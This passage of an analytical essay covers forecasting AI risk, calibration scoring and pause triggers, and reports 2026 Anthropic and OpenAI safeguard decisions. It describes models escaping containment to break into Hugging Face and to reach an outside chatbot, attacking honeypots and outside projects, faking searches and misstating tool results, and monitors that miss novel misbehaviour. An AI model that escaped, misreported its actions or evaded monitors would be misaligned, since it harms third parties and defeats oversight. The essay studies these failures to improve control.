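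In their experiment, Zhao and colleagues could not tell from a log of 7,200 agent runs whether either of two safeguards of the second kind was good enough. They then restarted only the runs that each safeguard would have blocked, using copies of the system saved at the point where the block would have happened. This led to the same decisions as live testing, with half as many calls to the agent. The coding agent's company should therefore save such copies from the start. It should also record when any harm occurred. Without that information, the researchers could not tell whether a safeguard would have stopped a run in time, and their upper estimate of the harm was up to 2.5 times as high.

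Letting the user dismiss an alarm keeps each interruption short. But users want their work finished, and if 99 alarms in 100 are false, they will learn to click "continue" without checking. The coding agent's company could let customers dismiss minor alarms, while sending any that involve passwords or live data to its own security staff.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing and explaining why, but rejects monitoring as a lasting answer to models that work around their restrictions, because they will get better at evading them. This is a strong objection, because every calculation here assumes that the company knows its detection rate. The company can at least look for a decline by having each new model attempt staged violations before release. If the monitor catches 90% of them with one model and 60% with the next, a steady count of detected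 incidents means the true number has risen by half.

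## Checking whether the forecasts and triggers work

After a year or two, the company has enough forecasts to check whether the probabilities were right and whether the rule led to good decisions. The answers can differ because a wrong probability does no harm if the correct one would have led to the same action. A perfectly calibrated forecast can also pass the trigger too late to help prevent a theft.

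### Scoring the probabilities

Suppose the risk team also forecasts each Monday whether the coming week will contain a serious unauthorised action, one that exposes a customer's passwords. At the safe rate of 2 per million sessions, about one week in seven does, so evidence builds up quickly. After 100 weeks, the team groups the weeks by the forecast it gave:

| Forecast | Weeks | Bad weeks expected | Bad weeks observed | Observed frequency |
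|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 3 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 6 | 20% |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 7 | 35% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 6 | 60% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. Here all four points are above the diagonal, so the forecasts were too low. A single point is weak evidence, since six bad weeks out of 30 are consistent with a true frequency anywhere from 8% to 39%. The total is better evidence, because the forecasts implied 14 bad weeks and there were 22. A total that high would occur only about 1% of the time if the forecasts were right.

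A reliability diagram checks only calibration, whereas scoring rules also reward sharpness. The two most common ones charge a penalty for each forecast and average the penalties, so a lower score is better:

> Brier penalty = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't
>
> logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Under the Brier rule, a 10% forecast gets a penalty of 0.81 if the week is bad and 0.01 if it isn't. The 30 weeks with a 10% forecast therefore add 6 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.01, or 5.1. The other groups add 2.8, 5.0 and 2.5, for a total of 15.4 and an average of 0.154. Someone who said 14% every week would have averaged 0.178, and someone who knew the final tally and said 22% every week would have averaged 0.172. The team's forecasts were therefore informative, even though they were too low. The logarithmic scores (0.483 for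 the team, 0.550 for the constant 14% and 0.527 for the constant 22%) rank the three forecasters in the same order.

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The two scores differ most at small probabilities. If the true chance of a breach is 2.5%, a forecaster who says 0.1% gets an expected Brier score only about 2% worse than one who says 2.5%, but an expected logarithmic score 49% worse. A forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty if the breach happens. For rare harms, the company should use the logarithmic score and reject forecasts of zero.

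### Replaying the trigger on past data

To check the rule itself, the company can run it over old logs day by day, note when it would have fired, and compare those dates with what happened. Suppose three years of logs contain six intrusions through the agent, all too small to count as major breaches. A replay might look like this:

| Trigger level | False alarms | Intrusions caught | Intrusions missed | Median warning |
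|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 21 | 6 | 0 | 19 days |
| 1% | 9 | 5 | 1 | 11 days |
| 2.5% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 days |

The company has to compare how early an alarm comes with how long the planned response takes. An alarm four days ahead leaves enough time to cut off the agent's access but not to finish a week-long review, so it counts as a miss if the planned response is a review. At $0.5 million per review, the 21 false alarms at the lowest level would have cost $10.5 million, plus the cost of any needless pauses.

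A replay can easily make the trigger look better than it is. Each day's forecast must use only what the company knew on that day, which excludes incidents that investigators confirmed later. The company also has to decide in advance how many days after an alarm an intrusion can occur and still count as caught. With six intrusions in three years, a 180-day window would make most alarms look successful by chance. If the company picks the trigger level that did best on these six intrusions, it should expect worse results on the next six. It could choose the level using the first two years of data and test it on the third, but that would leave very few intrusions for the test.

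If the company paused the agent and no breach followed, the company can't tell from its log, however carefully kept, whether the pause prevented a breach or was a false alarm.

If the forecaster is an AI model, it may already have learned how the old questions turned out. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that language models match the best human forecasters when those claims are based on questions that had already resolved, because many of the researchers involved admit that answers leaked to the models.

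### How many forecasts a check needs

A company can check forecasts of weekly events within a year or two, but not forecasts of rare ones. Suppose a forecaster says p₀ and the company wants to find out whether the true rate is really p₁. With a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the error, the usual approximation for the number of resolved forecasts is:

> n ≈ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

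| Stated rate | True rate | Forecasts needed | Time with one forecast every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | about 45 | 11 years |
| 1% | 2.5% | about 390 | 95 years |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 2,400 | 590 years |

The forecaster is wrong by a factor of three in both the top and bottom rows, but detecting the error takes more than 50 times as many forecasts for the rarer event. The middle row applies to the coding agent, because a 2.5% risk is at the pause level and a 1% risk is not. Telling those two risks apart would take 390 quarters of data on one agent, which the company will never have.

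A company that provides an AI agent to many customers could forecast each customer's risk separately and collect hundreds of resolved forecasts a quarter. But one flaw in the agent might lead to breaches at 30 customers in the same week, and those breaches would be closer to one independent event than to 30.

### What can stand in for a breach

The company therefore has to test its forecasting on other events. Serious unauthorised actions are the best substitute, because the same team forecasts them from the same logs, with much of the same reasoning. If the chance of such an action is one in seven each week, a year is long enough to reveal a threefold error in the forecasts. But a good record on these forecasts doesn't test the last step in the estimate, the assumption that one serious action in 200 leads to a major breach.

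Near misses, such as a session that exposed a password nobody stole, give more direct evidence about that link. Investigators can work out what would have had to happen next and which safeguard stopped it. Counting near misses is less useful. By the zero-failure rule, the company would need about 600 near misses without a breach to show that fewer than one in 200 lead to a breach, and a safe agent produces about eight near misses a year. The count also depends on how hard people look for near misses and whether staff are punished for reporting them.

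An exercise tests whether staff can act on a trigger. Someone enters a false forecast of 3% on an ordinary workday and times how long the head of security takes to cut off a test agent's access. This may reveal that the only person with the authority to act is on holiday, or that nobody has the right password. The exercise doesn't test the forecast, and it can't show whether managers would go through with a real pause that cost them $40 million.

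Planted test cases mostly measure how well a monitor detects bad behaviour that somebody has already imagined. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives unusually full results for the monitor that watches the company's own coding agents. It caught 100% and 99.1% of the violations in two sets of staged sabotage. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated as severe, it was right 97.6% of the time, but on 63 borderline ones it gave the severe rating only 69% of the time.

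OpenAI then removed each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn, to test how it would handle a type they didn't cover. The monitor still rated 95% of the severe cases as at least moderate, but it gave fewer than half of them a severe rating, and staff mainly reviewed cases with that rating. A company that looked only at the staged sabotage would have greatly overestimated its chance of noticing something new. OpenAI's replay of its long-running model's past misbehaviour, described earlier, has the same limit because it tests only known misbehaviour.

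Tests that plant a temptation for the model are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard hacking exercises that contained a honeypot, a weak system outside the assigned task that the model could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of attempts, while its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI warns that Astra's result doesn't establish how it would behave in other settings.

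The same document gives a good reason for that caution. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own simulated hacking exercises, in which Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted. These attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so nobody knows how closely these rates match its behavior in real use.

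### Predicted and observed rates at OpenAI

OpenAI has forecast how often new models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share of bad answers was the forecast. After release, the same grader graded real conversations with the new model.

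The main trial was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered their forecasts in March 2026, before its release. They revised them in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The outcome came from about 700,000 conversations in the second and third weeks of use. These are six of the 20 rates, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
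|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate, which is good for events this rare. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

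The errors were also lopsided. Nine forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low.

The simulation did not clearly beat a forecast of no change. It had the better logarithmic score for 11 of the 20 behaviours but a slightly worse average. It was more useful for the larger changes that a trigger is meant to catch, coming closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more.

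With the published rates, we can test a trigger retrospectively on real forecasts. Suppose OpenAI had ordered a review whenever the forecast exceeded the previous model's rate by a set factor. Seven of the 20 rates rose by a factor of about 1.5 or more, so a perfect trigger would have fired only for those seven.

| Review if the forecast is at least | Large rises caught | Large rises missed | False alarms |
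|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old rate | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 1.25 times | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.05 times | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A trigger level of 1.5, the obvious choice for catching rises of 1.5, would have missed almost all of the seven rises. The simulation predicted a fall for three of them (emotional reliance, calculator hacking and responses that reinforce delusions), so no sensible level would have caught those.

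Comparing one simulation with another works better, because biases that affect both models equally cancel out. Williams and colleagues give figures for such comparisons, covering nine kinds of prohibited content across three releases. Eight of the 27 actual rates rose by a factor of at least 1.5. A trigger that fired when the simulated rate rose by that much would have caught five of the eight and raised one false alarm, for a rate that rose by slightly less. These figures exclude calculator hacking, and the forecasts for two of the releases were retrospective.

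OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) now reports predicted changes in this way. It also states that OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the company had since changed the simulation so much. In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 answers. In July, its estimate for GPT-5.6 was 8.6 per 100,000, although it expected the two models to break its content rules about equally often on average. A company that improves its forecasting method should keep running the old version until the outstanding forecasts have resolved.

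The published comparisons for coding agents are less detailed. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 would take severe unwanted actions inside the company more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use found an increase of similar size, but the system card doesn't give the two figures side by side. For Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks and found 34 severe actions, against 73 for GPT-5.6. Given sampling error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so its rate of severe actions in real use could be higher than forecast. Excluding tasks in which either model showed this awareness gave a similar reduction of 57%.

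Outsiders can also try the method with public data. When Williams and colleagues replaced their private data with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With either dataset, a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss the rarest harms, such as a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### The record of AI forecasts

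Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have a longer record, and in the past two years they have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

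| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
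| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most people, but in both cases where the result fell outside the range he had formally forecast, he had predicted much slower progress than occurred. He says he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last. He also says he failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

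An older tournament points the same way. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at the probabilities that participants gave to the scores language models went on to achieve on three tests:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the three results had been independent, the probability of all three would have been 1 in 740 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 43 by the experts'. But better models tend to do better on every test, so the results were not independent, and the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than three. Even so, a trigger that required a 10% probability would not have fired on the superforecasters' estimates for MATH or MMLU.

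The bias isn't universal. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts made a year ahead were close on most benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was the hacking test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low, which is awkward for the coding agent's company. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people in the same survey overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a six-year-old survey of AI researchers on 32 milestones and judged it about right overall.

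Forecasters have also been too sure of themselves. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked people questions about AI and had them give ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answers. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could contain the answer.

AI systems may soon make many of these forecasts themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best forecasting programs by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. A program can also update a breach forecast every hour at little cost. But the coding agent's trigger depends on a conditional forecast, the chance of a breach if the agent keeps its access, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists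 conditional forecasts among the things that researchers still need to test.

### Correcting for past errors

The company's own record is the best basis for a correction. In the 100 weeks of forecasts above, doubling the odds behind each forecast turns 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% into about 10%, 18%, 33% and 67%. The corrected forecasts add up to 22.6 expected bad weeks, close to the 22 that occurred. Applying the same correction to every forecast is safer than replacing each one with the frequency observed in its group, because some groups contain only a few bad weeks. The company could get the same effect by keeping the original forecasts and lowering the trigger from 20% to about 11%.

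A company with a forecasting record like OpenAI's for GPT-5.4 could roughly triple the rates it forecasts before release. Doing so would have put 18 of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts at or above the observed rate, but it would also have produced many more false alarms. The tripled rates are therefore better suited to starting a review than to blocking a release.

A forecast of when a capability will arrive needs an earlier date and a wider range. The median date for a 160-hour time horizon was 9.2 months after METR's November report, with a 10% chance of reaching it within 6.3 months. Suppose past forecasts of this kind took 30% too long and the ranges were too narrow, so the company shortens the median by 30% and raises the spread from 0.3 to 0.5:

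> 9.2 × 0.7 × e^(−1.28 × 0.5) ≈ 3.4 months

The safeguard takes four months to build, so a company that accepts only a 10% chance of being late should already have started.

A correction should apply to the part of the forecast that was wrong. People underestimated test scores and revenue, but Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Faster progress in capability doesn't prove that each dangerous capability causes more harm than experts thought. In the earlier risk model, the chance of a breach was 1% plus 8% times the chance that agents had passed the 160-hour threshold. If forecasters put the chance that agents had passed it at 12%, the breach forecast is just under 2%. Doubling the odds that agents had passed the threshold raises that chance to 21% and the breach forecast to 2.7%, which is enough for a pause. Doubling the odds of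 a breach instead would raise the breach forecast to almost 4%, because it would also double the 1% risk from weaker agents. The record of capability forecasts gives no reason to raise that 1%.

Forecasters also learn from their errors. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and became more accurate afterwards. If the company then added 30% for his old bias, it would correct the same error twice. It should ask forecasters whether they have already adjusted, and re-estimate the correction each year from their recent forecasts.

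## Pauses and escalations since 2025

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on warnings by adding safeguards or stopping work. Some of these decisions came from a capability threshold in the company's own framework, and others came after something had gone wrong. The companies explained their decisions qualitatively and did not publish a probability for any of the decisions described here.

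### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the protections it calls ASL-3, which it had not applied to any earlier model. Its policy at the time required these protections for any model that reached an earlier version of the lower weapons threshold, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but it had not established that the model had done so.

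Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which people had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those without AI scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic decided that Opus 4's 2.5-fold improvement was too close to its level of concern to dismiss. It released Sonnet 4, with a 1.7-fold improvement, under its older, weaker protections.

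The decision did not delay the launch. Anthropic made the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal and ran programs that blocked dangerous exchanges about weapons. It set no end date for these protections but said it might relax them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. More than a year later, its policy still commits it to ASL-3.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out stronger safeguards in June 2025 because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and other tools by itself. OpenAI treated the model as High and turned on the safeguards that rating requires, again with no end date. It had no definitive evidence that the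 model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the rating a precaution.

Both companies applied a rule-out standard, which cost them fairly little because they could still sell the product. Under the cost-loss rule, that makes it reasonable to act on a low probability. But neither company gave a probability that its model had crossed the threshold. "Could not rule out" might have meant 5% or 50%, so readers can't tell whether the next model will get the same treatment.

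### Claude Opus 4.6 stays below the line

In February 2026 Anthropic had similar doubts about a different threshold, for AI research, but made the opposite decision. The threshold then in force applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that reaching it was getting harder to rule out.

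The finding rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff that METR later criticised. None of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. If they had been a random sample, up to 17% of staff could still disagree under the zero-failure rule. Colleagues who use the same model and talk to each other provide less evidence than a random sample would.

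Alongside Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, and rated that risk as very low but not negligible. The policy would have required something similar if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore did some of the extra work without deciding that it had to, and there was no pause.

I would call this sensible in the short run, since writing the report was more useful than a long argument about the word "automate".

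Outsiders can't compare the two decisions. Anthropic put Opus 4 in the stricter category because of doubt, but left Opus 4.6 in the looser one despite doubt. A rule such as "treat the threshold as crossed if the chance is above 10%" would have shown whether Anthropic was less worried the second time or had become more tolerant of risk.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release, and it announced this the next day. It based the conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, which showed significant advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI had not rated any earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, above High.

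OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place.

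The pause had no fixed length, and each piece of work could resume when it met the requirements. By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing had resumed, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a significant number of workloads as still paused. Safety and alignment work was first in the queue to move to the new environments.

It is debatable whether this was the halt that OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted by Fortune (2026), commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A literal halt would have stopped all work on Astra. OpenAI could reply that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that the commitment only requires it to specify the safeguards, which takes much less time than building them. But specifying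 safeguards is a weak condition for restarting, because a company can write a security standard in a day. In practice, OpenAI applied a tougher condition by requiring each workload to meet the standard.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. By OpenAI's own assessment, the August decision was therefore not a false alarm. A company that waited for proof would have left Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days. Astra is the clearest case so far for acting before the evidence is complete, though one success can't establish how often a "cannot rule out" judgment will be right.

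OpenAI released Astra before its next pause began on 20 September. The model's safeguards had changed since August, but it was no less capable, and OpenAI was now more certain that it was dangerous. Although Critical is OpenAI's highest threshold, the rating requires safeguards and does not bar a release.

### The July incident and the August pause

In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what could safely resume.

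The better-known pause became public on 18 August, when OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence that the model would behave as intended. In the announcement, OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

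OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The dates suggest that the incident mattered more for the two-week pause. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the pause as upcoming, but OpenAI wrote about it in the past tense. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, the pause began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. The first test results might still have contributed.

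Under the August announcement, staff are also expected to pause an activity if a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule-out standard is more precise than anything OpenAI has published about pausing over a capability.

### The September pause

On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the network's filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

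OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It planned to resume this work once it had confirmed that its fixes worked and had completed further attacks on its own systems. It would not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, and planned instead to start a new run with better alignment training.

The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. By then, OpenAI had added blocks at two independent layers of the network, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Neither this report nor TechSpot's gives an estimate of how likely another escape was before or after the fixes.

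### Thresholds and incidents

| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | Cause | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or internet tools in research, July | Incident | Varied by job | A decision that the job could safely resume |
| Astra work without the new security, 7 August | Threshold | Partly in force on 18 August | The job meets the stricter requirements |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Incident, perhaps also the threshold | Two weeks | Stronger environments and wider monitoring |
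| The largest planned training run | Both | No end date on 18 August | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, 20 September | Incident | 11 days | Confirmed fixes and further attack tests |

In an earlier case, OpenAI also paused staff access to its long-running model because of what the model had done rather than a test score.

The threshold led to a partial stop, and the incidents led to broader ones. This can be reasonable, because an incident can be much stronger evidence than a test. Suppose the coding agent's company thinks there is a 5% chance that its closed test environment has a serious hole. An agent would escape from a sound environment about once in 1,000 days and from a flawed one about once in 20. An escape on a given day is therefore 50 times more likely if there is a hole, so it raises the chance of a hole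 from 5% to about 72%. The company should write a trigger for such events as well as one for its forecasts, since a weekly forecast might not reflect an escape for several days.

On 25 July, Fortune reported that some safety experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might mean that OpenAI had already passed its own red lines. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Whether the break-in qualifies depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how much of the plan the models devised themselves.

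OpenAI said in July that the models had reduced refusals for the test, so customers would have used a version that refused more requests. This affects the risk of a released product, but it doesn't settle the experts' question, because a capability threshold depends on what a model can do, not on what it refuses. OpenAI kept Sol's rating at High and stressed that Astra had no part in the break-in.

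### What it takes to restart

To resume work, OpenAI had to finish tasks such as adding a block or completing a further round of attack tests. The conditions did not include a pass mark, so a round with no escapes in 50 attempts would satisfy them, as would one with none in 5,000.

Later findings suggest that the difference matters. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that OpenAI's own attacking agents found, among other things, ways to escape strengthened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. If these flaws were present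 on 1 October, the tests before the restart missed them.

A numerical condition might be 95% confidence that attackers would escape in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. By the zero-failure rule, this takes about 3,000 attempts with no escapes, which is feasible when AI agents make them. But the attempts would have to differ from each other, and one new trick could make the result worthless. The company should therefore also require an outside team to attempt an escape, and restart the count whenever anyone finds a new way out.

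The pauses were short compared with the pace of AI progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9% in two weeks. OpenAI gained enough time to repair its research systems, but a two-week pause would do little for a company that needs four months to build a safeguard. OpenAI said its security work had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no figure, which readers could have used to estimate the risk it had in mind.

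### Safety cases, staged reviews and a faster halt

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is dated 28 September, when that month's pause was still in force. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. Google DeepMind already asks for safety cases before some releases and large-scale internal uses, whereas OpenAI's guidelines apply to the training itself.

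OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. That is a good reason to avoid false precision, but a safety case still has to reach a conclusion, which could be a rough probability. A developer might argue that the chance of a model reaching the internet during a run is below 1%, and then review that argument if a model ever does.

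OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release, according to 日本時事新聞.

During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because the model may not have finished its safety training. Before staff start using the model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves. Before a public release, OpenAI adds more tests, including some by outsiders for the most capable models, and re-examines the alarms from internal use.

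Wider use raises risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose the coding agent has a 2% chance of causing a major breach over a million customer sessions. Over 10,000 staff sessions with the same access, the chance would be only about 0.02%, so a company could reasonably approve the internal trial but refuse the release. The risk per staff session could be higher if staff give the agent passwords that customers would not. A review at each stage lets the company estimate the risk for the access the agent is about to get.

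OpenAI also rebuilt the way it stops a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The output also stops if the system goes down. The halt works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to remove the remaining delay.

The 35-second halt begins only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. In September, up to 168 minutes passed between the model's first contact with the chatbot and the manual stop. With the same 15-minute detection time, an automatic stop order and a 35-second halt would have reduced this to about 16 minutes. Detection would account for nearly all of that time, so an instant halt would barely help. If an agent can copy a password in a few seconds, preventing the copy requires a block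 that acts beforehand, because even an instant halt would come too late.

Reliability matters as well as speed. If the automatic halt fails one time in 20 and staff then take as long as they did in September, the average exposure rises from 16 minutes to about 23. A company would need 59 successful drills in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate that high. Drills require few resources, and September's failure is a good reason to run them often.

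Monitoring on this scale is more expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. If the coding agent used $10 million of computing in 90 days, similar monitoring would cost about $2 million. That is worth paying if the monitoring cuts the chance of a $2 billion breach by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### Outside reactions

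Most outside experts quoted at the time were glad that OpenAI had stopped, but some thought it had acted late or disliked leaving the decision to the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, noted that OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in the three weeks before the Astra announcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in July that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in August that the whole field would have to coordinate, but said in a post quoted by ABC News that the company would "act unilaterally in the meantime". That goes further than Anthropic's policy, whose commitments to delay depend partly on competitors. OpenAI has also promised to press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow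 or stop.

In late September OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, including whether it stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from British academics. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision and called for independent oversight of how companies make such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the cause, so a restart should depend on evidence from outside those tests.

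The academics disagreed about slowing down. Barez saw momentum for it among developers and wanted to plan how to use a pause. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield thought slowing down was beside the point, and that governments should set enforceable limits instead of leaving companies to talk about restraint. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, favoured slower deployment while research continued. He compared the withheld model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought OpenAI was plainly right not to release it. He noted, however, that the public information did not show how likely the model was to do harm.

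## Who sets the threshold and when it may change

A trigger can fail even if every calculation behind it is sound, because the people who make the forecast, judge the result or write the rule may gain from continuing the deployment. Suppose the coding agent's true risk of a major breach is 4%. A $40 million pause would avert $64 million in expected losses, for a net gain of $24 million. But if customers and the public bear three quarters of the damage, the pause saves the company only $16 million and leaves it $24 million worse off. Even honest managers may then find reasons to estimate the risk at 2.4%, just below the pause level.

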